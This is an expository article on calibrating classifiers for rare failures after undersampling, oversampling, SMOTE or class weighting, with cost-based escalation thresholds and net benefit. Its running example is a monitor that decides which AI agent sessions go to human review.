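# Calibrating predictors of rare failures after resampling and class reweighting

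## Rare failures, rebalanced training data and calibrated probabilities

Many prediction problems concern rare events. Banks look for fraudulent payments, radiologists look for tumours on screening images, and companies that run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) look for sessions in which an agent does serious damage. Each is a binary classification problem, in which a model uses a case's features to estimate the probability that it is a failure (coded 1) rather than harmless (coded 0). In fraud detection, harmless cases commonly outnumber fraudulent ones by about 100 to 1, and *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) cites other applications where the ratio reaches 100,000 to 1.

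Engineers often rebalance the data they use to train models that predict rare failures, making the failures artificially common. Rebalancing developed as a way to help classifiers catch more rare cases, but it also inflates the predicted probabilities of failure, which does harm when someone acts on the probability itself.

Suppose a company's AI agents complete one million sessions, and 1,000 of them contain a serious failure, such as deleting files the agent should have kept. A monitoring model scores every session. Establishing what really happened requires a human reviewer or a stronger, more expensive model, so the company escalates only some sessions for that check.

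The base rate (also called the prior or the prevalence) is the share of failures in a given population, here 0.001. Much of the arithmetic is easier in odds, p/(1 − p), because evidence multiplies them, or in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.001 means odds of 1 to 999 and log-odds of −6.91; a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. If a warning sign is 100 times as common in failures as in harmless sessions, a session that shows it has odds of 100 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. Counting sessions gives the same result. Suppose that, in a million sessions, half of the 1,000 failures show the sign (500 sessions) and so do 0.5% of the harmless sessions (4,995). Then about 9% of the sessions that show the sign are failures. In log-odds, multiplying by 100 becomes adding its logarithm, 4.61, so −6.91 + 4.61 = −2.30.

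### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier gets right. A monitor that never flags anything classifies 999,000 of the million sessions correctly, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A monitor that catches 800 of the 1,000 failures but raises 5,000 false alarms makes 5,200 errors, so its accuracy is 99.48%. Most companies would be glad to have the second monitor, even though its accuracy is lower than that of a monitor that catches no failures.

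Chawla and colleagues encountered this problem in a set of 11,183 mammogram samples, of which 260 were calcifications. Labelling every sample as normal gives an accuracy of 97.68%. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) recall in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* that a decision tree trained on those data reached only about 97%. An algorithm that minimises total errors can therefore produce a rule that misses nearly every rare case.

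One response was to rebalance the training data. Chawla and colleagues describe an early case, a 1996 study by Solberg and Solberg on telling oil slicks from look-alikes in radar images. Solberg and Solberg had 42 slicks and 2,471 look-alikes. They drew 100 examples from each class, repeating slicks as needed, and trained a decision tree on the balanced set. The tree misclassified 14% of the slicks and 4% of the look-alikes.

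In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues dispute the diagnosis behind this response. They blame the accuracy measure and the habit of flagging only cases above a probability of 0.5. In the million sessions, a monitor's probability exceeds 0.5 only when the evidence is more than 999 times as common in failures as in harmless sessions, and few warning signs are that strong. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated events with a 1% base rate, logistic regression (a model that adds up weighted features to get the log-odds) typically flagged none of them at that cut-off. Such a model may still rank the cases well. The critics are right to object to the 0.5 cut-off, because it treats a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely true.

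### How rebalancing works

An example data set records the number of failed commands and the number of deleted files in each of ten sessions. Eight sessions are harmless. The two failures are at (6, 4) and (4, 3), the coordinates Chawla and colleagues use in their worked example.

*Undersampling* discards harmless cases at random. The engineer keeps two of the eight harmless sessions and trains on four sessions in total. The remaining data is all real, but the training set loses most of the information about harmless behaviour.

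*Oversampling* repeats failures at random. The engineer draws from the two failures with replacement until there are eight, then trains on sixteen rows. This neither removes nor adds information.

*SMOTE*, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new failures between real ones. For a real failure xᵢ, the algorithm finds its nearest neighbours among the other failures (five of them in the original version), picks one neighbour xⱼ at random, draws a random number λ between 0 and 1, and places a new failure at

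x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

With xᵢ = (6, 4), xⱼ = (4, 3) and λ = 0.5, the new failure is at (5, 3.5). Generating three new points from each of the two real failures brings the total to eight. Each real failure has only the other as a neighbour, so all six synthetic points fall on the line segment between them.

*Class weights* change the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, without changing the data. Each case's loss is multiplied by the weight of its class. The "balanced" setting of *compute_class_weight*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, divides the number of cases by the number of classes times the size of the class. For the ten sessions, that gives 10/(2 × 8) = 0.625 for a harmless case and 10/(2 × 2) = 2.5 for a failure. An error on a failure then counts four times as much as the same error on a harmless case, which has the same effect on the loss as including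 each failure four times.

| Method | Ten sessions (harmless / failures) | One million sessions (harmless / failures) |
|---|---|---|
| No rebalancing | 8 / 2 | 999,000 / 1,000 |
| Undersampling | 2 / 2 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Oversampling | 8 / 8, with repeats | 999,000 / 999,000, with repeats |
| SMOTE | 8 / 8, of which 6 synthetic | 999,000 / 999,000, of which 998,000 synthetic |
| Class weights | 8 at 0.625 / 2 at 2.5 | 999,000 at 0.5005 / 1,000 at 500 |

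Fully balancing the classes is a convention, and an engineer can just as well stop at one failure for every ten harmless cases. Engineers can also combine the methods, as Chawla and colleagues did when they paired SMOTE with undersampling in their experiments.

They invented points to reduce overfitting. A decision tree splits the space of features into boxes, and when the same few failures are repeated many times, the tree draws small boxes around them. Points spread between the failures lead to larger boxes, which new failures are more likely to fall into. On the mammogram data, trees grown on heavily repeated cases were much larger than trees grown with SMOTE and recognised fewer of the rare cases. SMOTE assumes that whatever lies between two failures would also be a failure. Sometimes such a point could not exist, like the session above with 3.5 deleted files. (Chawla and colleagues offer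 a variant for data that mix continuous and categorical features.) The method still spread widely, and Intharah and colleagues counted 34,416 works citing the SMOTE paper by November 2026.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model's scores rank failures above harmless cases, regardless of how accurate the scores are as probabilities. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of failures caught against the share of harmless cases flagged as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

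A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns probability p, a share p are failures. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call this "moderate" calibration, the third of four levels. The weakest level, mean calibration, requires only that the average prediction match the base rate. The strongest requires the correct probability for every combination of features, which they consider unattainable in practice.

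A model can have either property without the other. A monitor that assigns 0.001 to every session is perfectly calibrated and tells a reviewer nothing. The opposite case is more dangerous because it looks like success. Here two monitors sort the million sessions into the same three groups:

| Group | Sessions | Failures | Observed share | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.999 |
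| Middle | 19,000 | 380 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.953 |
| Low | 980,000 | 220 | 0.00022 | 0.00022 | 0.183 |

Both monitors rank the sessions in the same order, so they have the same AUC, 0.884, and would score the same on any other measure based only on rank. But Monitor A is calibrated, while Monitor B's probabilities add up to nearly 200,000 failures when there are only 1,000.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using data from two million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a very slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham selected 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUC would therefore have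 meant selecting almost twice as many men for treatment. Researchers often don't check calibration. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, medical machine-learning studies omit it more often than any other performance measure.

### Why log loss and squared error aim at the true probability

Accuracy is a poor target for training, and the two losses most often used instead are log loss and squared error. If p is the predicted probability of failure, log loss, also called cross-entropy, is −ln p when the case is a failure and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless. Squared error is (1 − p)² for a failure and p² for a harmless case. The average squared error over a data set is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a way to score forecasters that a dishonest one could not game (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper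 scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

Consider a group of sessions with identical features, of which a share η are failures, and let the monitor assign p to all of them. The average squared error in the group is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = η(1 − η) + (p − η)²

The term η(1 − η) does not depend on p, so no monitor can reduce it. The term (p − η)² is zero only at p = η. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) sets out this short proof alongside the matching one for log loss:

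−η ln p − (1 − η) ln(1 − p) = H(η) + KL(η ‖ p)

The entropy H(η) is the loss that remains even with the right probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between two probability distributions and is zero only when they coincide. So the loss again has its minimum only at p = η. Statisticians call such a loss strictly proper.

With η = 0.02, as in the middle group above, log loss averages 0.098 per session at p = 0.02, 0.139 at p = 0.001 and 0.693 at p = 0.5. Squared error penalizes a monitor much less for understating a rare risk. At p = 0 it averages 0.0200, against 0.0196 for the true probability, a difference easily lost in noise, whereas log loss becomes infinite as soon as one failure occurs. Absolute error is not proper, because its average here is 0.02 + 0.96p, which is lowest at p = 0. Accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5 is the same for every p below 0.5, so it does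 not distinguish 0.02 from 0.49.

The proof concerns averages over a population, but training minimises an average over a sample. When the training data are a representative sample of the company's sessions, the target is the failure probability in those sessions. Rebalancing raises the share of failures among sessions with given features, so the target under the same losses becomes that higher share.

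A model may be poorly calibrated even when its training data has not been resampled or reweighted. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give an example with one feature and two equally common classes, the first spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the second from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 in the overlap and 1 above it. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-curve, so it is badly calibrated even though it minimises log loss among such curves. Very flexible models can instead overfit a small training set, so that low training loss no longer means low loss on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no simple, smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss by much.

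They also object to a line in the scikit-learn user guide which said that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* now uses the more careful wording "more likely". Logistic regression with an intercept and no penalty on its coefficients guarantees only mean calibration on the training data, meaning that its predicted probabilities there add up to the number of failures. This balance property holds because the derivative of the log loss with respect to the intercept, which equals the sum of the predictions minus the number of failures, is zero at the minimum. If such a monitor is trained on the million unaltered sessions, its probabilities for those sessions add up to exactly 1,000.

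### When a ranking is enough

A team with time to review 100 sessions only needs the sessions ranked by risk. With either monitor A or monitor B, the 100 would come from the same group of 1,000, and the team would find about 40 failures. The same is true whenever a team reviews a fixed number of sessions from the top of the list down.

Other decisions depend on the predicted probability itself. The number of reviewers to hire depends on how many failures to expect, and comparing sessions scored by different monitors requires a common scale. Deciding whether to review a particular session requires weighing the cost of the review against the chance that it finds something. *Notes on Parameter Tuning*, from the documentation of XGBoost, a popular library for ensembles of decision trees, makes the same distinction. It recommends balancing the class weights for users who care only about AUC, and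 tells those who need the right probability that they "cannot re-balance the dataset". That is stricter than necessary, because an engineer who knows the sampling rates can often correct the probabilities afterwards, but uncorrected probabilities do lead to bad decisions. If a review is worth its cost whenever the chance of a failure exceeds 1%, Monitor A sends 20,000 sessions to the reviewers, including 780 of the 1,000 failures, while Monitor B sends all one million sessions.

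## Setting the escalation threshold from the costs of errors

The 1% in that example was an assumption. A company that knows roughly what a review and a missed failure cost can set its own threshold instead. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule for doing so from a cost matrix, which lists the cost of each action in each situation. Suppose a review costs $20, a missed failure costs $10,000, and a review always catches the failure in time to prevent the damage.

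| | Session is harmless | Session contains a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | $20 | $20 |
| Let it pass | $0 | $10,000 |

Escalating a session costs $20 whatever it contains. Letting it pass costs $10,000 × p on average, where p is the probability of failure. Escalation is therefore cheaper when p is above 20/10,000 = 0.002.

For any other matrix, the same comparison gives the threshold

p* = (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁)

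where the first index is the action (1 for escalating) and the second is the truth (1 for a failure). Here c₁₀ − c₀₀ is $20, the extra cost of escalating a harmless session, and c₀₁ − c₁₁ is $9,980, the saving from escalating a failure. Elkan requires both differences to be positive. If a missed failure cost less than the $20 review, escalation would never pay.

A probability of 0.002 means odds of 1 to 499, so the company accepts up to 499 false alarms per failure caught. Five hundred reviews cost $10,000, which is exactly the damage that the one catch prevents. This exchange rate applies to the least suspicious session still worth reviewing, and the average is usually much better. Monitors A and B rank the million sessions identically, but the rule produces very different bills:

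| Policy | Sessions reviewed | Failures missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 1,000 | $10.0 million |
| Monitor A, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 1,000 | $10.0 million |
| Monitor A, threshold 0.002 | 20,000 | 220 | $2.6 million |
| Monitor B, threshold 0.002 | 1,000,000 | 0 | $20.0 million |

With Monitor A there are about 25 false alarms per failure caught. With Monitor B, the company pays twice what it would pay with no monitor. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this kind of loss. When miscalibration changes the decision, the loss per case is the distance between the true failure rate and the threshold, multiplied by a constant from the cost matrix (here $10,000). For the 980,000 sessions in the low group, the loss is just under $18 each, or $17.4 million.

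Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that recalibrating a score and applying the cost threshold gives the best decisions possible from the score alone. If the true failure rate never falls as the score rises, moving the cut-off on the raw score works equally well. For Monitor B, any cut-off between 0.183 and 0.953 would reduce the cost to $2.6 million. But to find that range, the company needs to know how the scores relate to real failure rates, which is the same information that recalibration requires.

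### Filling in the matrix

A common, shorter formula divides the cost of a false alarm by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive it after subtracting the cost of the correct decision from each column of the cost matrix. Skipping that step hardly matters when reviews cost $20, since the threshold is then 0.001996 instead of 0.002. If each review cost $2,000, the threshold would be 0.167 instead of 0.2.

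Elkan warns against a related mistake, measuring costs from different baselines. In his example, the published cost matrix for a data set on German bank loans has 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for the other two outcomes. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the customer is, so both refusals should have the same entry. Correcting the matrix leaves the threshold for refusing at a one-in-six chance of default, because the correction changes the costs of lending and refusing by the same amount for any given customer. But the mistake does affect totals. Elkan compares a bank that has one customer for each of the four outcomes with a bank that has four customers who all borrow and repay. The true difference in their assets is 8, while the published matrix gives 6. A company that wants to know how many dollars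 its monitor saves could make the same mistake.

Reviewers usually miss some failures. If they catch only 80% of the failures they see, reviewing a failed session prevents $8,000 of damage on average, and the threshold rises to 20/8,000 = 0.0025.

A third action, such as stopping the agent automatically, may also be available. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) gives the two thresholds for that case, assuming calibrated probabilities and error-free review. If stopping a harmless session costs $200, the lower threshold is still 0.002 and the upper threshold is 1 − 20/200 = 0.9, above which it is cheaper to stop the session without review.

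### Moving the threshold by resampling

Many classifiers cut at 0.5 by default. Elkan's first theorem is a recipe for changing the training data so that such a cut has the effect of a different threshold. To make a cut-off of p₀ on the new model correspond to a threshold of p* on the original probabilities, the engineer multiplies the number of harmless training cases by

[p*/(1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀)/p₀]

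With p₀ = 0.5 the second factor is 1, and with p* = 0.002 the first is 1/499, so the engineer keeps all 1,000 failures and about 2,002 of the 999,000 harmless sessions. Discarding the other harmless sessions at random multiplies every session's odds of failure by 499, so odds of 1 to 499 become even. Giving each harmless session a weight of 1/499 has the same effect in theory. The theorem applies to true probabilities, which a model fitted to 3,002 sessions will only approximate.

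The theorem can also be used in reverse to find the threshold a team has implicitly chosen by balancing the classes without considering costs. Balancing to 1:1 multiplies the number of harmless sessions by 1/999, and setting p*/(1 − p*) equal to 1/999 gives p* = 0.001, the base rate. A team that balances its data and uses a cutoff of 0.5 is therefore escalating every session whose true probability of failure exceeds the base rate, whatever its errors cost. If a review costs $20, that threshold is right only if a missed failure costs $20,000.

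The mismatch can be expensive. Suppose a missed failure costs only $500, so the right threshold is 0.04. Monitor A then escalates only the high group, which costs $20,000 in reviews and $300,000 in missed failures. A balanced monitor with the same ranking, cut at 0.5, escalates the high and middle groups for a total of $510,000, more than the $500,000 cost of reviewing nothing. The implied threshold also changes when it shouldn't. If agents improve until only 1 session in 10,000 fails, it drops to 0.0001 for a newly balanced monitor, though neither cost has changed.

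In a study of ovarian tumours by Van den Goorbergh and colleagues, lowering the cut-off had much the same effect as rebalancing the training data. They trained logistic regression models on 2,695 patients, 19.2% of whom had a malignant tumour. At a cut-off of 0.5, the models trained on unaltered data detected about 30% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 96% of the benign ones. With either a cut-off of 0.192 or rebalanced data and a cut-off of 0.5, the models detected 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 74% to 78% of the benign ones.

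Setting the threshold at the base rate serves to maximize the average of two rates: the share of failures caught and the share of harmless sessions cleared. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* proves that, under mild conditions, both balanced training and a suitably moved threshold approach the best possible value of this average. But the average treats one percentage point of failures (10 sessions) as equal in value to one percentage point of harmless sessions (9,990). Ling and Sheng mention setting the costs in inverse proportion to class frequency when they are unknown, and SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Cost-Sensitive Learning* list the same heuristic. This bases the cost of a failure on how rare it is, but rarity doesn't make a failure more damaging.

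### Putting the costs into training or into the threshold

An engineer who knows the costs can weight the training loss by them, or train on the unaltered data and use the costs afterwards to set the threshold. Elkan recommends setting the threshold, arguing that changing the class balance has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found that resampling, moving the threshold and changing the cost matrix all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve. Each method therefore amounted to choosing a point on that curve, and moving the threshold does this without retraining.

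Probabl's *Miscalibration caused by data points reweighting*, a tutorial from a company that supports scikit-learn, shows the drawback of using weights for this purpose. On synthetic data with about 1.5% rare cases, a logistic regression with a threshold of 0.5 caught 44% of them, and 96% of its alarms were correct. With balanced class weights, it caught 71%, but only 7% of its alarms were correct. The two models had the same ROC curve, but the weighted one was badly miscalibrated.

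There is still a serious argument for weighting. A model with limited capacity can't get every probability right, and the company doesn't need most of that precision. It escalates sessions at 0.3 and 0.6 alike, so capacity used to distinguish them is wasted, whereas confusing 0.001 with 0.004 changes a decision. *Predict then optimize or predict and optimize* argues that predictions need to be accurate only insofar as accuracy improves the decisions.

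Decision trees provide some evidence for it. In *Instance weighting versus threshold adjusting for cost-sensitive classification*, Zhao (2007) trained six kinds of model on 13 data sets with cost ratios of 1:5, 1:1 and 5:1. Weighting did not change the ROC curves of naive Bayes and barely changed those of logistic regression and neural networks. It greatly changed the curves of trees, rule lists and decision tables, because different weights led the algorithms to pick different features. Each version of these models tended to do best near the costs used to train it. This seems to contradict Elkan, but pruning, which cuts back a grown tree, may explain part of the disagreement. Elkan found pruning highly sensitive to class balance and advised against it, while Zhao kept the software's default settings, which include it.

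Recent results on neural networks are mixed. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on chest X-rays, giving pneumonia 99 times the weight of any other class. They compared these with classifiers trained without weights, whose probabilities they converted afterwards to reflect the same 99:1 ratio. The classifiers trained without weights did better even on the weighted loss itself, averaging 0.749 over five runs, against 0.805 for weighted training. For cats in a standard set of small photographs, the loss was 27% lower. The gains in classifications were smaller, and for two of the four chest conditions there were none. Without the conversion, the unweighted classifiers did worse than the weighted ones.

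Autor and colleagues attribute the result to the shape of the weighted loss. Under 99:1 weights, the best output for a patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia is 0.96, and for a patient with a 50% chance it is 0.99. Distinguishing the two patients barely lowers the loss, so training does little to improve the distinction. At very low probabilities, weighting instead makes distinguishing patients lower the loss more. A monitor for rare failures makes most of its decisions in that region, so the capacity argument may still apply there. The experiments also involved many classes, and Autor and colleagues note that earlier two-class studies found no such clear disadvantage.

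Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, report the opposite tendency for milder weighting. They trained deep networks with Beta losses, which spread the emphasis over a range of plausible cost ratios. These networks had lower misclassification costs than networks trained with ordinary log loss, and also higher AUC.

Ordinary log loss gives more weight to low thresholds than the capacity argument suggests. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) restates the classical result that log loss is the cost of a model's decisions summed over all possible thresholds, spaced evenly in log-odds. Thresholds from 0.001 to 0.01 therefore count about as much as thresholds from 0.09 to 0.5. For a monitor with two classes, the sensible default is to train without cost weights and set the threshold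 afterwards. A weighted model is worth trying if the model is small or tree-based, provided the engineer corrects its probabilities for the weighting and compares the two models at the threshold the company will use.

### Costs that vary between cases or over time

Keeping costs out of training helps when they vary from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment of x dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank x dollars, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of x. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains it $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x), which is 15% for a $100 payment and about 2% for a $10,000 payment.

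*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out that every case in effect gets its own threshold. An agent working on a disposable test machine might do $500 of damage, so the threshold for its sessions is 0.04. An agent with write access to a customer database might do $200,000 of damage, so its threshold is 0.0001. A session with a 1% chance of failure therefore goes to a reviewer if the agent can write to the database, but not if it is working on the test machine. One monitor can serve both agents, but it has to be calibrated within each group of sessions. A monitor that overstates the risk on test machines and understates it on databases can look calibrated overall and still miss the expensive failures.

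Costs also change. If a stronger model takes over the reviews at $2 each, the threshold falls from 0.002 to 0.0002. The company then only has to update the threshold, whereas it would have to retrain the predictor if the costs were built into the training weights.

An alternative is to try many cut-offs on labelled validation data and keep the one with the lowest total error cost. Ling and Sheng note that this needs only a good ranking, not accurate probabilities. But the search has to be repeated whenever the costs change, and if the validation data contain few failures, one or two of those failures can determine which cut-off is chosen.

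### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how useful a model is at a chosen threshold t. If TP is the number of failures escalated, FP the number of false alarms and N the number of cases,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit weights each false alarm by t/(1 − t) relative to a caught failure. At t = 0.002 this weight is 1/499. Per million sessions, Monitor A escalates 780 failures and 19,220 harmless sessions, so its net benefit is 0.000780 − 0.019220/499 = 0.000741. This is equivalent to catching 741 failures per million sessions with no false alarms. At $9,980 each, catching those failures is worth $7.4 million, which is the difference between the $10 million bill without reviews and the $2.6 million bill with Monitor A.

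Reviewing nothing has a net benefit of zero. Reviewing everything has one of 0.001 − 0.999/499 = −0.001002, and Monitor B has the same net benefit at this threshold. A model has to beat both simple policies to be worth using. The calculation needs test data with the real base rate, since a balanced test set contains far too few false alarms.

A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of escalating every case and of escalating none. In the ovarian tumour study, van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that the models trained on rebalanced data had negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 and above. For doctors who wanted at least a 30% chance of cancer before referring a patient for specialised surgery, following those models was worse than referring nobody.

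Measures like this are not the norm in machine learning. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, including ICML, a large general conference.

### Uncertain and extreme costs

Few companies know the cost of a missed failure to within a factor of two. If the review cost is fixed, overestimating the cost of a failure tenfold lowers the threshold by a factor of ten, or about 2.3 in log-odds, and underestimating it tenfold raises the threshold by the same amount.

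| Cost of a missed failure | Threshold | What Monitor A escalates |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.02 | High group; middle group breaks even |
| $10,000 | 0.002 | High and middle groups |
| $100,000 | 0.0002 | All one million sessions |

How much an error in the assumed failure cost matters depends on where the scores lie. Monitor A gives no sessions scores between 0.00022 and 0.02, so any failure cost from $1,000 to about $89,000 leads to the same 20,000 reviews. An error that crosses the upper end of that range can be much more expensive in one direction than the other. Assuming $10,000 when the true cost is $100,000 raises the company's total cost from $20 million to $22.4 million, while assuming $100,000 when the true cost is $10,000 raises it from $2.6 million to $20 million. With a monitor that has a finer scale of scores, the number of reviews would change more gradually with the assumed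 failure cost.

Balancing the classes to 1:1 without correcting the result multiplies the predicted odds of failure by 999. This has the same effect on decisions as overstating the cost ratio 999-fold, which is a larger error than most companies would make by guessing their costs.

People who cannot name a cost can often say how many false alarms they would tolerate per failure caught, and this number determines the threshold. For example, tolerating 99 false alarms per failure caught gives a threshold of 0.01. A team can also work out what cost its current threshold implies. If it pays $20 per review and uses a threshold of 0.5, it is acting as if a missed failure cost $40.

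When the answers still vary, the team can compare monitors across all the thresholds it considers plausible. If one monitor's decision curve is higher throughout, the choice doesn't depend on the exact cost. If the curves cross, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the cost of decisions over the plausible range only. The ordinary Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally, so those between 0.0002 and 0.02 contribute only about 2% of the weight. A monitor could therefore score better because of its performance at thresholds nobody will use.

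Using a single cost of $10,000 also ignores how much failures vary in severity. The company can instead divide failures into severity classes, multiply each class's probability by its cost, and escalate when the sum exceeds the price of a review. Suppose a session has a 0.5% chance of a $1,000 failure, a 0.05% chance of a $10,000 failure and a 0.002% chance of a $1 million failure. The expected losses are $5, $5 and $20, for a total of $30, so a $20 review is justified. The least likely failure accounts for two thirds of that total. A single threshold on the overall probability of failure can't reproduce this rule, because two sessions with the same overall probability may have very different expected losses.

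A cost-based threshold doesn't work for catastrophes. If the worst outcome would cost $10 billion, a $20 review pays for itself whenever the probability of that outcome is above 2 in a billion. A million sessions without a catastrophe can only rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above about 3 in a million, and at that rate the expected loss is $30,000 per session. No score learned from such data can justify letting a session pass without review. The company does better to base these decisions on what an agent is able to do. It can review every session that has dangerous permissions, or remove the permissions, and use the cost threshold only for sessions whose worst outcome it could afford.

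## How rebalancing changes the predicted probabilities

For a model that learns the true probabilities of its training data, the 999-fold inflation of the odds after balancing follows from Bayes' rule.

### The shift in the odds

Let π be the base rate in the company's sessions and τ the share of failures in the rebalanced training data. For a session with features x, let f₁(x) be how common those features are among failures and f₀(x) how common they are among harmless sessions. By Bayes' rule,

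original odds = [π/(1 − π)] × [f₁(x)/f₀(x)]

Random resampling changes the number of sessions of each kind but not what they look like, so f₁ and f₀ stay the same:

rebalanced odds = [τ/(1 − τ)] × [f₁(x)/f₀(x)]

Dividing the rebalanced odds by the original odds cancels the features, which leaves the same factor for every session:

[τ/(1 − τ)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Going from a base rate of 0.001 to 0.5 multiplies all odds by 1/(1/999) = 999. On the log-odds scale, every session moves up by ln 999, or 6.9. Monitor B is Monitor A with exactly this shift. Milder rebalancing gives a smaller factor:

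| True probability | One failure per ten harmless cases (factor 99.9) | One failure per harmless case (factor 999) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

With full balancing, the gap between the true and predicted probability is largest when the true probability is about 3%, which becomes 97%. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) worked out how the probabilities targeted with and without resampling are related. In their simulations and in data from a large stroke trial, both logistic regression and tree-based models were very poorly calibrated when trained on artificially balanced data.

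The factor is a ratio of odds, not of base rates. Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, warn against confusing the two. If rebalancing raises the base rate from 0.001 to 0.5, the ratio of base rates is 500, about half the true factor of 999.

The factor is the same for every session only if the sampling does not depend on the features. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the example of a study that compares all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. The two groups differ in how likely they are to see a doctor, as well as in their health. A company would make the same mistake if it took its failures from customer complaints and its harmless sessions from all its logs.

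*Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) gives the more general formula. For a case with features x, sampling multiplies the odds of failure by the chance of keeping a failure with those features divided by the chance of keeping a harmless case with them. If an engineer keeps every failure, 1 in 100 of the short harmless sessions, and 1 in 10,000 of the long ones, the odds rise by a factor of 100 for short sessions and 10,000 for long ones.

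### What each method costs in precision

Undersampling to balance keeps 1 harmless session in 999, and oversampling repeats each failure 999 times on average. Class weights reach the same target through the loss. If a group of identical sessions has a share η of failures, and the weights are w₁ for failures and w₀ for harmless sessions, the average log loss is

−w₁η ln p − w₀(1 − η) ln(1 − p)

The expected weighted loss is lowest when p/(1 − p) = (w₁/w₀) × η/(1 − η), where p is the predicted probability of failure, η is the true probability, and w₁ and w₀ are the weights on failures and non-failures. The "balanced" weights of 500 and 0.5005 have a ratio of 999, so the predicted odds again rise 999-fold.

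With unlimited data, the three methods would therefore give a sufficiently flexible model the same probabilities, but with limited data they differ in precision, which depends mostly on the number of failures. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves that when events are rare, the variance of the estimated coefficients is inversely proportional to the number of events, however many other cases there are. In one simulation, the data grew from 1,000 cases to 1 million while events became rarer, so the expected number of events rose only from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the slope fell about ninefold, close to the eightfold increase in events and far less than the thousandfold increase in data.

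Discarding most of the harmless cases can therefore lose very little precision. When the features have only weak effects, Wang's formula implies that keeping m harmless cases per failure multiplies the variance of the estimates by 1 + 1/m. The variance doubles with one harmless case per failure and rises by 10% with ten. The increase is larger when the features have strong effects. In a simulation with 100,000 cases, about 0.4% of them failures, equal classes gave clearly worse estimates than the full data, but keeping a tenth of the harmless cases, about 25 per failure, did almost as well as the full data.

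Undersampling does more damage when some rare types of harmless session resemble failures. Suppose 100 failures and 500 harmless sessions involve mass deletion of files, so a session with mass deletion has a 17% chance of being a failure. If undersampling keeps 1 in 999 harmless sessions, it keeps an average of 0.5 harmless sessions with mass deletion. More often than not it keeps none, and the training data then contain no evidence that mass deletion can be harmless.

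Fithian and Hastie designed a remedy for this. A rough pilot model scores every case, and the engineer then keeps each case with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it. A harmless session with a pilot score of 0.17 has a 17% chance of staying in the data, so about 83 of the 500 harmless mass deletions remain. If the logistic model is correct and the pilot is good, the variance is exactly twice that of a fit to all the data. Making the acceptance probabilities five times as large reduces it to 1.2 times. The shift in the log-odds now differs from case to case, but the engineer knows the shift for each case and can subtract it.

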